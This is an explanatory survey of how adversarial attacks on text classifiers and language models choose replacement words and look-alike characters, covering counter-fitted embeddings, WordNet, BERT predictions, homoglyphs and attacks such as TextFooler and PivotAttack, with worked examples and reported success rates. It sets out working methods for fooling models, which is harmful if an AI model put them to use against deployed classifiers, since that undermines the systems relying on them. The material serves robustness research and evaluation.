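# Substitution candidates in adversarial attacks on text: nearby words and look-alike characters

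## What is a candidate pool, and what part does it play in an attack on text?

An adversarial attack on text changes a few words or characters so that a machine-learning model makes an error but a human reader still understands the text the same way. Spam filters, sentiment classifiers and translation systems are typical targets. Most attacks work by substitution. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, found that replacing a word or character is far more common than inserting, deleting or reordering one. The candidate pool is the set of replacements that an attack may try for a given word or character. The pool for "movie" might hold "film" and "picture", and the pool for the letter "a" might hold a Cyrillic letter that looks identical.

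The altered text is an adversarial example if the model under attack (the target model) handled the original correctly but fails on the new version. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives a five-word example. A sentiment classifier built on BERT, a language model from 2018, rated "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence, but "Spotless performance by the actor" as negative with 100% confidence.

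Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, require two things of an adversarial text X′ made from an original X: that F(X′) ≠ F(X), where F is the target model's prediction, and that Sim(X′, X) ≥ ε, where Sim is a similarity score and ε a minimum that the attacker sets. The second condition stands in for a human reader's judgment, so whether an altered text qualifies depends heavily on how similarity is defined. Roth and colleagues discuss an attack on a translation system that changed "Save me it's over 100°F" to "Save me it's over 102°F", after which the German output read 22°C. The altered sentence passes a test of whether a reader would grow suspicious but fails a test of whether the meaning stayed the same.

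### Why text needs a pool at all

Attacks on image classifiers don't need a candidate pool. The attacker computes the gradient, which gives the direction of change for every pixel that most increases the model's error, and shifts all the pixels slightly in that direction. This works because a pixel's value can change by a small amount and still be valid. Words can't be adjusted this way. A model turns each word into a list of numbers, but slightly changing the numbers for "perfect" almost always produces a list that doesn't correspond to any word.

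Gradients are still of some use. If x is the numerical form of the original text and x′ the form after a swap, the product (∂l/∂x) · (x′ − x) estimates how much the swap will raise the model's loss l, its measure of error. One backward pass through the model is enough to score every possible swap. The estimate assumes that the loss is close to linear around x and that the rest of the text stays fixed. Roth and colleagues think that neither assumption usually holds, though searches that use the estimate tend to succeed anyway. Some attackers use the gradient to draw up a shortlist and then test each entry on the model directly. Either way, the gradient only ranks replacements, so the attacker still needs a list of them to start from.

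### The four parts of an attack

Morris and colleagues split every attack on text into four components, and later work has largely kept the scheme. The goal function defines success, such as any wrong label or one particular wrong label. The transformation is the rule that generates replacements, which form the candidate pool. The constraints exclude replacements that break a requirement, such as keeping the same part of speech or staying close to the original meaning. The search method determines which of the remaining replacements to try, and in what order.

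*Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the division between candidate pools and search with the input "I love this movie". The pool for "love" is {like, favor}, the pool for "movie" is {film, picture}, and the other two words have empty pools. The search may take at most one word from each pool, which allows eight altered sentences, and this number grows exponentially with the length of the text. The search does not depend on how the pools were built, so an attacker can pair any search method with any replacement rule.

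Attackers usually generate a large pool of candidates and then filter it. The candidates that survive form the effective pool, which can be much smaller. This pool can also change during an attack, because a constraint on the whole sentence depends on which other words the attacker has already changed. Attackers can filter characters the same way. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) describes several look-alikes for the digit 7. Some look quite unlike a 7, and popular chatbots recognize many of the look-alikes. The study kept a look-alike only if people could read it easily and the chatbot could not identify it when asked.

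Because the parts of an attack can be changed separately, it is easy to credit the wrong one for a better result. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) complain that papers proposing a new search often also change the replacement rule or the constraints, so readers can't tell whether an improvement comes from a better search or from a looser definition of a permitted text. They cite, among other examples, Jin and colleagues, who compared their own attack with an earlier one that filtered its candidates differently.

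### What the attacker can see

The attacker's choice of search method depends on their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients. With score access, the attacker can only submit texts and get back a label and the model's confidence in it. With label-only access, the attacker gets back only the label. Each submitted text counts as one query. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, argue that label-only access is the realistic case because most commercial interfaces return no scores. They also argue that queries are limited because they cost money and submitting many near-identical texts may expose the attacker.

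Without scores, the attacker cannot tell a replacement that nearly worked from one that did nothing. Label-only attacks therefore tend to swap random words for random synonyms until the label flips, then put original words back wherever the error survives without the change. Despite having less information, these attacks succeeded more often than a score-based attack at small query budgets. Guo and colleagues attacked BERT on film reviews averaging 20 words, with 50 queries per review, and the label-only attacks succeeded on 90.7% of them, against 13.7% for TextFooler, the score-based attack of Jin and colleagues. At 150 queries the figures were 94.6% and 73.2%. TextFooler uses one query per word before it replaces anything, which is a large share of a budget of 50. The random start does lead to heavier editing. At 50 queries, the older label-only methods changed between 22% and 31% of the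 words, and the new method, LBA, changed 14%.

### One review, step by step

In the classic setting, the attacker can see the model's scores, and the standard search is greedy search by word importance. The example is again the review "Perfect performance by the actor". Morris and colleagues report the 99% and the final 100%; the numbers and candidates in between are invented to show the mechanism.

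The attacker first submits the review unchanged and gets a positive score of 0.99. Then come five more queries, each with one word deleted. Without "perfect" the score falls to 0.55, without "performance" to 0.90, without "actor" to 0.97, and without "by" or "the" it hardly moves. The importance of a word is this drop:

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w)

Here F_Y is the model's score for the correct label Y. If deleting a word flips the label, Jin and colleagues add the rise in the new label's score, which moves such words to the top of the ranking. They also remove function words like "by" and "the", since replacing them often breaks the grammar. The order of attack is now "perfect", "performance", "actor".

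Next the attacker fetches the pool for "perfect". Suppose it holds "flawless", "spotless", "ideal" and "perfection". A part-of-speech check removes "perfection", and a check on the similarity of the whole sentence removes "ideal", leaving an effective pool of two. "Flawless" gives a positive score of 0.97. "Spotless" flips the label, and the attack ends after eight queries. If several candidates had flipped the label, the attacker would have kept the one that left the sentence most similar to the original.

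Without "spotless" in the pool, the search and the target model are the same, but the best available replacement is "flawless", which lowers the score by 0.02. The attacker keeps that replacement and tries the pool for "performance", then the pool for "actor". If no candidate in those pools flips the label either, the attack fails.

The search is greedy, meaning it decides on each word once and never goes back. It can miss good combinations because replacements interact. Liu and colleagues found a case where one swap raised the target model's score for the wrong label more when "cinema" was already in the text than it did alone. Their search can undo or replace earlier choices.

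The ranking matters more when the share of words changed is fixed than when the search can try every word. When Jin and colleagues picked words at random but changed the same share of them, BERT's accuracy on attacked short film reviews was 68.3%, compared with 11.5% with the ranking. Yoo and colleagues let their searches run through every word with unlimited queries, and on the same kind of review 17.6% of attacks succeeded in random order and 17.0% with the ranking. Both rates were low because their filters were stricter. So the ranking mostly reduces the number of edits needed. On longer Yelp reviews it helped more, but the replacement rule and its filters made a larger difference. The same ranked search succeeded on 33.7% of those reviews with neighbours from an embedding space and on 91.9% with words from HowNet, a database that breaks meanings into basic units.

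These results are for BERT-era models, but the method is still in use. Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, count greedy selection among the most widely used approaches. With synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet as the pool, it succeeded on 98% of long film reviews against Llama 3, an open model from 2024, and changed 7% of the words. On short news items, it succeeded on 67% and changed 28% of the words. Llama 3 is well behind the leading models of 2026.

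### Nearby words and look-alike characters

A pool like the one for "perfect" can come from word embeddings, which assign each word a vector so that words used in similar ways have vectors close together. The common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, cos(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|), which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The attacker fills the pool with the words whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the original word's vector.

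A look-alike pool supplies altered spellings of a word. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) gives the example of "performance" and "performаnce", where the second has a Cyrillic а (U+0430) in place of the Latin a (U+0061). These numbers are code points, which the Unicode standard assigns to the characters of the world's scripts. The two words look the same to a human reader, but the tokeniser, which cuts text into units from a fixed vocabulary before the model processes it, works from code points rather than letter shapes. It turns a familiar word with one foreign letter into rare fragments or a marker for unknown text. Look-alikes this close are called homoglyphs. Others are plainly visible, such as "dem0cr@ts" and "democrāts", which *CRYPTEXT* (2023) lists as machine-made variants of "democrats".

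One attack can use both kinds of pool. *TextBugger* (2018) tries several edits on each important word, including replacing a character with a visually similar one and replacing the word with each of its five nearest neighbors in an embedding space, and keeps whichever edit works best.

### Measures

Four numbers describe how an attack went. After-attack accuracy is the target model's accuracy on the test inputs once the attacker has altered them. Attack success rate is the share of inputs, correctly classified before, on which the attack causes an error. When the attacker leaves alone the inputs that the model already got wrong, the second follows from the first:

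success rate = (original accuracy − after-attack accuracy) / original accuracy

Jin and colleagues cut BERT's accuracy on short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%, a success rate of about 87%. The attack changed 16.7% of the words and used 166 queries per review. Comparing query counts across papers takes some care because Belde and colleagues average over successful attacks only, leaving out failures that tried every option, whereas Guo and colleagues set a query budget and count every query toward it.

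None of the four shows whether a human reader still understands the text the same way. Guo and colleagues asked ten volunteers to label altered film reviews. For LBA, which did best of the five attacks they tested, the volunteers gave the original label 90.6% of the time on long reviews and 70.4% on short ones. Some short reviews are hard to judge even unaltered (GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, got 91.5% of the originals right), but that accounts for only part of the gap. In a fair number of the "successes" on short reviews, the attack probably changed the text's meaning.

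## How are candidate words found in an embedding space?

When an attacker chooses candidates from a word's nearest neighbours in an embedding space, the quality of the candidates depends first on the word vectors. GloVe, a widely used method from 2014, derives its vectors from counts of which words occur near each other in a very large body of text. It relies on the distributional hypothesis, the assumption that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts.

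Words with opposite meanings also appear in similar contexts. Most sentences that can contain "expensive" can also contain "inexpensive". In *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016) list the five words nearest to "expensive" in GloVe: "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive". Two of the five mean roughly the opposite. The nearest words to "east" are "west", "north", "south", "southeast" and "northeast". An attacker who chose substitutes from such lists would often reverse the meaning of a review, so a classifier would be right to change its answer.

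### Counter-fitting

Mrkšić and colleagues developed counter-fitting while working on dialogue systems, not attacks. A dialogue system that confuses "cheap" with "expensive" recommends the wrong restaurant. Counter-fitting adjusts word vectors that have already been trained. It takes a list S of synonym pairs and a list A of antonym pairs, and moves the vectors to reduce a loss function with three terms. The distance between two words is d(u, v) = 1 − cos(u, v), which is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. In the formulas, v is a word's original vector and v′ is its adjusted one.

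The first term pushes antonyms apart:

AR = Σ max(0, δ − d(v′_u, v′_w)), summed over the pairs (u, w) in A

With δ = 1, an antonym pair adds to the cost until its vectors are at right angles. The second term pulls synonyms together:

SA = Σ max(0, d(v′_u, v′_w) − γ), summed over the pairs (u, w) in S

With γ = 0, a synonym pair adds to the cost until its vectors point the same way. The third term preserves the rest of the space:

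VSP = Σ max(0, d(v′_i, v′_j) − d(v_i, v_j)), summed over every word i and every j in N(i)

N(i) is the set of words that originally lay within 0.2 of word i, and the third term increases whenever one of them moves further away. This term is needed because the two lists cover only part of the vocabulary. Without it, "expensive" could move towards its listed synonyms and away from good neighbours that are on neither list. The procedure minimises C = k₁·AR + k₂·SA + k₃·VSP, and Mrkšić and colleagues set the three weights equal.

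Suppose the lists contain one antonym pair and one synonym pair for "expensive", and that "pricey" is a close neighbour on neither list. With invented distances and all weights at 1, the costs might change like this:

| Pair | Relation | Distance before | Cost before | Distance after | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| expensive, inexpensive | listed antonyms | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| expensive, costly | listed synonyms | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
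| expensive, pricey | unlisted neighbours | 0.15 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Total | | | 1.15 | | 0.30 |

"Pricey" has moved 0.05 farther from "expensive", and the sum counts this change twice, once from each word. That small loss is worth accepting because the other two pairs improve so much. Before the adjustment, the antonym was closer to "expensive" than the listed synonym was. Afterwards, the antonym is much too far away to be included in any sensible candidate pool.

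The real lists held 31,828 synonym pairs and 12,802 antonym pairs for a vocabulary of 76,427 words. The synonyms came from the Paraphrase Database, a collection of phrases with equivalent meanings, and the antonyms came from the same database and WordNet. A full run took less than two minutes on a laptop. Mrkšić and colleagues tested the result on SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people have ranked by similarity of meaning. The correlation between the GloVe ranking and the human ranking rose from 0.41 to 0.58. WordNet's antonyms alone raised it to 0.52 and the Paraphrase Database's synonyms alone raised it to 0.46, so most of the benefit for GloVe came from pushing opposites apart. The correlation for Paragram-SL999, a set of vectors trained on paraphrases, rose from 0.69 to 0.74. The average annotator's ranking had a correlation of 0.78 with the combined human ranking.

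Counter-fitting also changes some pairs on neither list, because moving one word affects its neighbours. Mrkšić and colleagues examined 17 of the worst errors in the Paragram vectors and found that counter-fitting fixed eight, including five on neither list. It left other pairs too close, such as "groom" and "bride" or "dinner" and "breakfast". After counter-fitting, the nearest GloVe neighbours of "expensive" are "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". This list has no antonyms, but "afford" can't replace "expensive", so most attacks that use these vectors add filters.

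### Deciding how near is near enough

The simplest selection rule takes the k nearest words as candidates. Every word then gets the same number of candidates, so a word with no close synonyms gets more distant words. A similarity floor instead admits any word whose cosine similarity to the original exceeds a set value. This can produce many candidates for a word in a crowded part of the space and none for an isolated one. A fixed radius works similarly but limits the Euclidean (straight-line) distance between the vectors.

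If all vectors have length 1, a floor on cosine similarity is equivalent to a radius, since |u − v|² = 2 − 2·cos(u, v). A radius of 0.5 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.875, and a floor of 0.7 to a radius of about 0.77. In the example above, "costly" has a similarity of 0.90 after the adjustment and passes both tests. "Pricey", at 0.80, is above the floor but lies 0.63 away, outside the radius of 0.5.

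Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method*, use a radius and nothing else. They counter-fit GloVe vectors and define the pool for a word w as

S(w, δ) = {ŵ : |ŵ − w| ≤ δ}, with δ = 0.5

The pool has no maximum size. The attack can handle a large pool because it has white-box access and ranks the candidates by gradient, instead of querying the model once for each candidate. Wang and colleagues report that it is about 20 times faster than earlier attacks and about as effective. They wanted the speed for adversarial training, which trains a model on altered texts and needs new ones throughout.

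They also fix each pool at the start, using the original word. Otherwise, an attack that changes the same position several times could drift, for example from "film" to "picture" and then to "painting", even though each step stays within the radius.

### Eight neighbours and a genetic search

Many attacks limit both the number of candidates and their distance from the original word. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) takes the eight nearest words in counter-fitted GloVe and drops any that are more than 0.5 away. A language model trained on a billion words then scores how well each remaining word fits its surroundings, and the attack keeps up to four of the best. From these, it inserts the word that most raises the target model's score for the wrong label.

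The attack picks words to replace at random rather than by importance, favouring words with many neighbours within the radius and skipping common articles and prepositions. It searches with a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of altered texts over several generations. The first generation has 60 versions of the original, each with one word replaced. In each generation, the algorithm draws pairs of parents, preferring texts that the target model comes closest to misclassifying. It builds a child by taking each word at random from one parent or the other, and then replaces one more word in the child. The best text of each generation carries over unchanged to the next. The search stops after 20 generations if it hasn't succeeded.

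The target for film reviews was an LSTM, a type of neural network common before BERT, with 90% accuracy on long reviews from the IMDB website. The attack could change at most 20% of the words in a review. It succeeded on 97% of 1,000 reviews and changed 14.7% of the words on average. In one review, "terrible" became "horrific" or "horrifying", "considered" became "regarded" and "kids" became "youngsters", and the label changed from negative (78% confidence) to positive (60%). When Alzantot and colleagues applied the same replacement step greedily, without a population, only 52% of attacks succeeded.

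The attack also succeeded on 70% of 500 examples against a model for textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences it was allowed to change averaged nine words, and it could replace at most 25% of the words, so it could usually replace only two.

Re-implementations sometimes change an attack's published settings. Morris and colleagues include the Alzantot attack in TextAttack, but they label its 0.5 limit as a mean-squared-error distance rather than a Euclidean one. If the limit applies to the squared distance, it admits words up to 0.71 away, which for vectors of length 1 lowers the minimum cosine similarity from 0.875 to 0.75. The TextAttack version also appears to use the counter-fitted Paragram vectors instead of GloVe. Two papers that both report "the Alzantot attack" may therefore have used rather different pools of candidate words.

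Genetic search is still used. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) evolves a population of texts with the same two aims, making the classifier assign a wrong label and keeping the text close to the original.

### TextFooler's filters

TextFooler, by Jin and colleagues, starts with a much larger pool and filters it more heavily. It takes up to 50 of the nearest words in the counter-fitted space and requires a cosine similarity above 0.7. Jin and colleagues chose both numbers by experiment. Allowing more words or a lower similarity gives more variety, but the altered text differs more from the original.

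The second filter keeps only candidates with the same part of speech as the original word. The third inserts each remaining candidate into the text and compares the old and new versions with the Universal Sentence Encoder, which turns a sentence into a single vector. The filter discards the candidate if the cosine similarity of the two vectors is below a threshold ε. The candidates that pass form the effective pool, and the target model scores each one.

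As in the "perfect performance" example, the attack finally chooses the label-flipping candidate with the highest sentence similarity. If no candidate flips the label, it chooses the one that most lowers the score for the correct label.

In this example, a classifier rates the hotel review "The rooms were expensive and small" as negative with a score of 0.90. The first five candidates in the table are the neighbours of "expensive" that Mrkšić and colleagues list for counter-fitted GloVe, and "inexpensive" shows what happens to an antonym. The numbers are invented, and ε is 0.85.

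| Candidate | Word similarity | Same part of speech? | Sentence similarity | Score for "negative" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| costly | 0.90 | yes | 0.95 | 0.81 | label unchanged |
| pricy | 0.86 | yes | 0.91 | 0.38 | label flips |
| overpriced | 0.83 | yes | 0.80 | | fails sentence check |
| pricey | 0.80 | yes | 0.93 | 0.46 | label flips; chosen |
| afford | 0.72 | no | | | fails part-of-speech check |
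| inexpensive | 0.10 | | | | fails similarity floor |

TextFooler tests three candidates on the target model. "Pricy" and "pricey" both flip the label. "Pricy" lowers the score the most, but TextFooler chooses "pricey" because it leaves the sentence closer to the original. "Costly", the closest synonym, would have changed the meaning least for a human reader, but it does not flip the label.

Each filter has weaknesses. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, the attack without the sentence check replaced the adjective "expressive" with "diction", a noun that the part-of-speech filter must have let through. With the check, the replacement was "affective". Even with all the filters, the attack changed "One man shows the ransom money to the other" to "One man testify the ransom money to the other". Both words are verbs, and "testify" is related to another sense of "show", but the new sentence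 is neither grammatical nor sensible.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, point out that TextFooler's sentence check compares only a window of seven words on each side of the replaced word. Jin and colleagues write that the comparison is with the original text, but their pseudocode uses the already altered text, which would let many small changes add up.

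TextFooler lowered BERT's accuracy by similar amounts on IMDB reviews (from 90.9% to 13.6%) and short film reviews (from 86.0% to 11.5%). The IMDB reviews averaged 215 words, and the attack changed 6.1% of the words, or about 13 per review. On news items averaging 43 words, accuracy fell from 94.2% to 12.5%, but the attack had to change 22.0% of the words. A longer text has more words to replace, each with its own pool of candidates, so the attacker can usually change a smaller share of them.

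TextFooler also needed far fewer queries than the genetic search. In *BERT-ATTACK*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) report 1,134 queries per IMDB review for TextFooler and 6,493 for the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues, which still left BERT with an accuracy of 45.7%. They ran the genetic attack on only 50 reviews, so its figures are rough, and the two attacks differ in both candidate pool and search method.

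All of these results are dated. The BERT model that Jin and colleagues attacked in 2019 had 110 million parameters, and they trained it separately for each task. Their figures show how fragile that generation of classifiers was, but the same percentages may not hold for a large language model of 2026.

### Words from dictionaries and language models

An attacker can also take candidates from WordNet instead of measuring distances between word vectors. WordNet groups words into sets of synonyms, with one set for each sense of a word, and the usual pool combines the sets for all of a word's senses. For "recommend" in "I highly recommend it", Chiang and Lee note that "commend" is the only candidate from the sense of praising something. The pool also includes "urge" and "advocate" from another sense, to push for something, and neither fits the review. There is no threshold to set, so the size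 of the pool depends on how many senses and synonyms WordNet lists.

In *SemAttack*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022) exclude broader and narrower terms from the WordNet pool, since these can produce replacements such as "rank" for "fifth". They also keep only synonyms with the most frequent part of speech in the set, because the noun "use" and the verb "use" have different synonyms.

HowNet, a database that breaks meanings into basic units called sememes, leads to a different rule. Two words can usually replace each other if a sense of one has the same sememes as a sense of the other, even if no dictionary lists them as synonyms. A few sememes describe a meaning only coarsely, so words for quite different things can share the same description, which can make the candidate pools large.

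An attacker can use a masked language model to find words that fit the sentence. For any position in a text, BERT assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary, and the attacker takes the K most probable entries as candidates. Hiding the original word first has a drawback, which Li and colleagues illustrate with the sentence "I like the cat". Once "cat" is hidden, "dog" is just as plausible, because nothing in the remaining sentence indicates which animal was there.

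BERT-Attack leaves the original word in place and uses BERT's predictions for that position, so the predictions reflect the word as well as its surroundings. One pass through the model also gives candidates for every word in the text, whereas hiding the words one at a time would take a pass for each.

Chiang and Lee's summary reverses this and wrongly lists BERT-Attack among the attacks that mask the word. Li and colleagues' description is explicit and should take precedence. The confusion may arise because BERT-Attack does mask words at an earlier stage, when it measures how important each one is to the target model.

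BERT's tokeniser splits rare words into pieces, and the model predicts replacements for each piece rather than for the whole word. If a word has t pieces and the attacker takes K predictions for each, there are K^t combinations, so three pieces with ten predictions each give 1,000. BERT-Attack ranks the combinations by their probability under the language model and keeps the top K.

As with GloVe, antonyms are a problem here because they fit the same contexts as the words they replace. For sentiment tasks, BERT-Attack removes them using the synonym dictionaries from the counter-fitting work. It also removes function words. Li and colleagues acknowledge that antonyms and unrelated words still sometimes get through. The attack cut BERT's accuracy on IMDB reviews to 11.4%, slightly lower than TextFooler had, using 454 queries per review, less than half as many as TextFooler.

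SemAttack also uses nearest neighbours, but gives a word a different vector in each context. An ordinary embedding has one vector for "experienced", whether the text mentions "experienced sales reps" or "what I've experienced here". To separate these two senses, Wang, Xu and their co-authors collect up to 100 Wikipedia sentences for each common word and run them through BERT, which produces a vector for the word in each sentence. These vectors form a large space in which one word can occupy several regions.

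When the attack reaches "experienced" in a review, it computes the vector for that particular use and finds the k nearest vectors. Many of them belong to the same few words, and only words that appear among them more often than a set threshold enter the pool. The pool includes "skilled" and "trained" when "experienced" is an adjective, and "encountered" and "saw" when it is a verb. The method needs no dictionary, so it can work in any language that has a BERT model, and the paper also applies it to Chinese.

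SemAttack then searches partly in the target model's own embedding space. With white-box access, it calculates a small shift of each word's vector that would push the model towards the wrong label, and picks the word from the pool that lies closest to the shifted vector. On Yelp reviews with five possible ratings, it cut a BERT classifier's accuracy from 70.6% to 2.4% while changing fewer than 5% of the words. The attacker can also combine the contextual pool with WordNet synonyms and deliberate typos, so SemAttack's results don't always reflect the contextual neighbours alone.

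### Pools in recent attacks

Attacks still use counter-fitted vectors ten years after Mrkšić and colleagues introduced them. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), designed for label-only access, takes the 50 nearest words by cosine similarity in the counter-fitted space. Its published settings include no minimum similarity. The method is new mainly in how it chooses which words to replace.

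PivotAttack looks for a small group of words that largely determines the prediction. If these pivot words stay in place, random changes to the rest of the text should leave the label unchanged at least 85% of the time. The attack builds the group one word at a time, testing each possible addition on altered copies of the text. In "It's hard to resist his enthusiasm", the pivot words were "hard" and "resist", which together change the sentiment in a way that neither does alone. A method that scores words separately can miss such a pair.

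After finding the pivot words, the attack fetches their pools and favors the replacement that keeps the whole sentence closest to the original, measured by a sentence embedding. The attack can use 100 queries per text, including up to 80 to find the pivot words. If it uses all 80, the remaining 20 are too few to test every word in even one pool of 50. The attack therefore has to rely on the sentence embedding, which requires no queries, for much of the selection.

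Liang and colleagues tested PivotAttack on older classifiers and on two small language models, Gemma 3 with one billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion. "Zero-shot" models received only a prompt with instructions and, in some cases, a few examples. "Fine-tuned" models had further training on the task. Each cell gives the accuracy before the attack and then the attack success rate.

| Target model | Short film reviews | Yelp reviews | Yahoo questions |
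|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.0%, 47.5% | 96.5%, 9.7% | 79.1%, 39.7% |
| Gemma 3, zero-shot | 71.5%, 62.2% | 81.7%, 39.8% | 19.6%, 88.7% |
| Qwen2.5, zero-shot | 79.7%, 44.1% | 89.0%, 16.1% | 23.7%, 93.5% |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | 97.0%, 32.1% | 98.3%, 3.9% | 64.0%, 46.2% |

The highest success rates are the least informative. Before any attack, the zero-shot models misclassified about four in five of the Yahoo questions, which fall into ten topics. Liang and colleagues define the success rate only as the proportion of examples that end up misclassified, and it isn't clear whether this includes texts the model already got wrong. The success rate is higher than the original error rate in every test they report, as expected if those texts count, but this doesn't prove that they do. If they do, more than three quarters of the 93.5% success rate for Qwen2.5 would be mistakes the model made before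 the attack.

The fine-tuned Qwen2.5 is a better test because it was accurate on most tasks. PivotAttack succeeded on about a third of the short film reviews but only 3.9% of the Yelp reviews, which are about seven times longer. With 100 queries, an attacker can't explore a long text thoroughly. PivotAttack beat the seven other attacks on all five classification datasets for this model, but on three of them it led by less than half a percentage point. Both language models are much smaller than the leading systems of 2026.

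Some attacks also still take candidate words from masked language models. VIWHard, a 2025 attack that Liang and colleagues used for comparison, draws its replacements from such a model and combines them with a genetic search.

Ioannou, Shiamishis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning*, used BERT-based replacements to test Google's Gemini and Meta's LLaMA models on legal tasks. A software library replaces 30% of the input tokens with words that suit the context, without a search, and the model then answers once under the usual instructions. For some datasets, they reduced the share to 15% because 30% distorted the text too much. With such distortion, a wrong answer may mean that the question has changed, which is harder to rule out in law, where a single word can decide a case.

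They conclude that the models remain vulnerable to altered inputs across languages. Because the replacements were chosen without feedback from the target model, the experiment tests how well a model handles reworded text in general. An attacker who could try several candidates from each pool would probably do more damage. The models' limited accuracy on unaltered text also restricted how far it could fall. On unaltered multiple-choice questions from law exams in English, Gemini 1.5 Flash answered 48% correctly and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 74%.

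A language model can also rewrite the whole sentence. The attacker asks for a version with the same meaning in different words, submits it to the target model, and asks for another if the label doesn't change. At each step, the language model can continue with almost any word in its vocabulary, rather than choosing from a pool drawn up in advance for each word. The rewritten sentence may have a different length and word order, so often no single new word corresponds to an original one. Checks such as the word-similarity floor no longer apply, and the attacker has to compare whole sentences. In 2021, Wang and colleagues considered slowness the main drawback of paraphrasing attacks. Language models have since made paraphrases much easier to produce, but it is still difficult to check that each one preserves the meaning.

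## Are the nearby words real synonyms?

Counter-fitting and the later filters should leave an attacker with words that mean the same as the original. Chiang and Lee tested whether they do by sorting candidates with WordNet. They started from short news items that TextFooler had altered to fool a BERT topic classifier. For each word the attack had replaced, they built three pools of 30 candidates: the nearest counter-fitted vectors, BERT's top predictions with the word hidden, and BERT's top predictions with the word left in place. The table gives the average number of each kind of candidate per pool.

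| Source of the pool | Synonyms, right sense | Synonyms, wrong sense | Antonyms | Inflected or derived forms | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted neighbours | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word left in place | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

The counter-fitted pools averaged 0.22 right-sense synonyms, so at least 78% of them had none. BERT's predictions did worse and included some antonyms. The antonym count of zero for counter-fitted neighbours is less impressive than it looks, because Chiang and Lee looked up antonyms in WordNet, which also supplied some of the antonym pairs that counter-fitting pushes apart. They would have counted an opposite that WordNet doesn't list as an "other" word.

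One news item had the headline "Second Private Team Sets Launch Date for Human Spaceflight". The 30 neighbours of "sets" include "establishes" and "determines", but also "gambling" and "toys". The neighbours of "team" include "squad", "computers" and "appliance". TextFooler's version of the headline begins "Second Privy Remit Set Lanza Timeline".

### Synonyms in the wrong sense

A dictionary, like an embedding space, can supply words with the wrong meaning. Chiang and Lee examined PWWS, a 2019 attack that takes its candidates from WordNet and applies no filters for meaning or grammar. Of the 26,600 replacements PWWS made in 4,140 altered news items, only 20.2% were synonyms in the right sense, while 75.4% were synonyms in a wrong sense and about 3.8% were other forms of the same word.

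In the earlier example, "I highly recommend it", PWWS doesn't check which sense of "recommend" the text uses. It puts "commend", which fits, in the same pool as "urge", which doesn't, so it can produce "I highly urge it". In one of the news items, "a scientist who analyzed his blood" became "a scientist who analyzed his lineage".

The percentages are approximate because software assigned the senses, and it can pick the wrong one. An appendix to the paper also gives a different count for the same 26,600 swaps, in which 16.2% were synonyms in the right sense. On either count, about four in five swaps were not synonyms in the right sense.

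### Why the filters miss bad candidates

TextFooler's filters don't seem to remove most of the bad words from the pool. "Other" words made up 90.7% of the average counter-fitted pool and 90.9% of the 49,510 swaps in TextFooler's successful attacks on the news classifier. Right-sense synonyms made up 0.7% of the pool and 0.8% of the swaps. The comparison is rough, since TextFooler starts from 50 neighbours and then picks whichever word misleads the model, but the filters should have changed the mix more than this.

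The word-similarity floor can help only if good candidates score higher than bad ones. Chiang and Lee tested whether they do by comparing right-sense synonyms with one kind of bad candidate at a time. At a given floor, precision is the share of words meeting the floor that are right-sense synonyms, and recall is the share of right-sense synonyms that meet the floor. Lowering the floor raises recall but usually reduces precision. The area under the precision-recall curve is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. It is 1 if every right-sense synonym scores higher than every bad candidate, and about 0.5 if the scores don't distinguish the two kinds and both are equally common.

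Suppose two synonyms have similarities of 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong-sense words have 0.7 and 0.5. A floor of 0.75 admits only the first synonym, so precision is 1. To admit the second, the attacker must lower the floor to 0.6, which also admits the wrong-sense word at 0.7 and reduces precision to 2/3. The area under the precision-recall curve is about (1 + 0.67)/2, or 0.83. If the wrong-sense words scored 0.9 and 0.7 instead, precision would be 1/2 at both points and the area would be 0.5.

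| Right-sense synonyms compared with | Area |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Synonyms in a wrong sense | 0.627 |
| Inflected or derived forms | 0.433 |

The floor therefore works well against antonyms, as counter-fitting was meant to ensure, and against unrelated words. It does little against wrong-sense synonyms, because each word has one vector for all its senses. The figure of 0.433 means that inflected forms such as "recommends" tend to be closer to the original word than its synonyms are, so raising the floor tends to remove synonyms before inflected forms.

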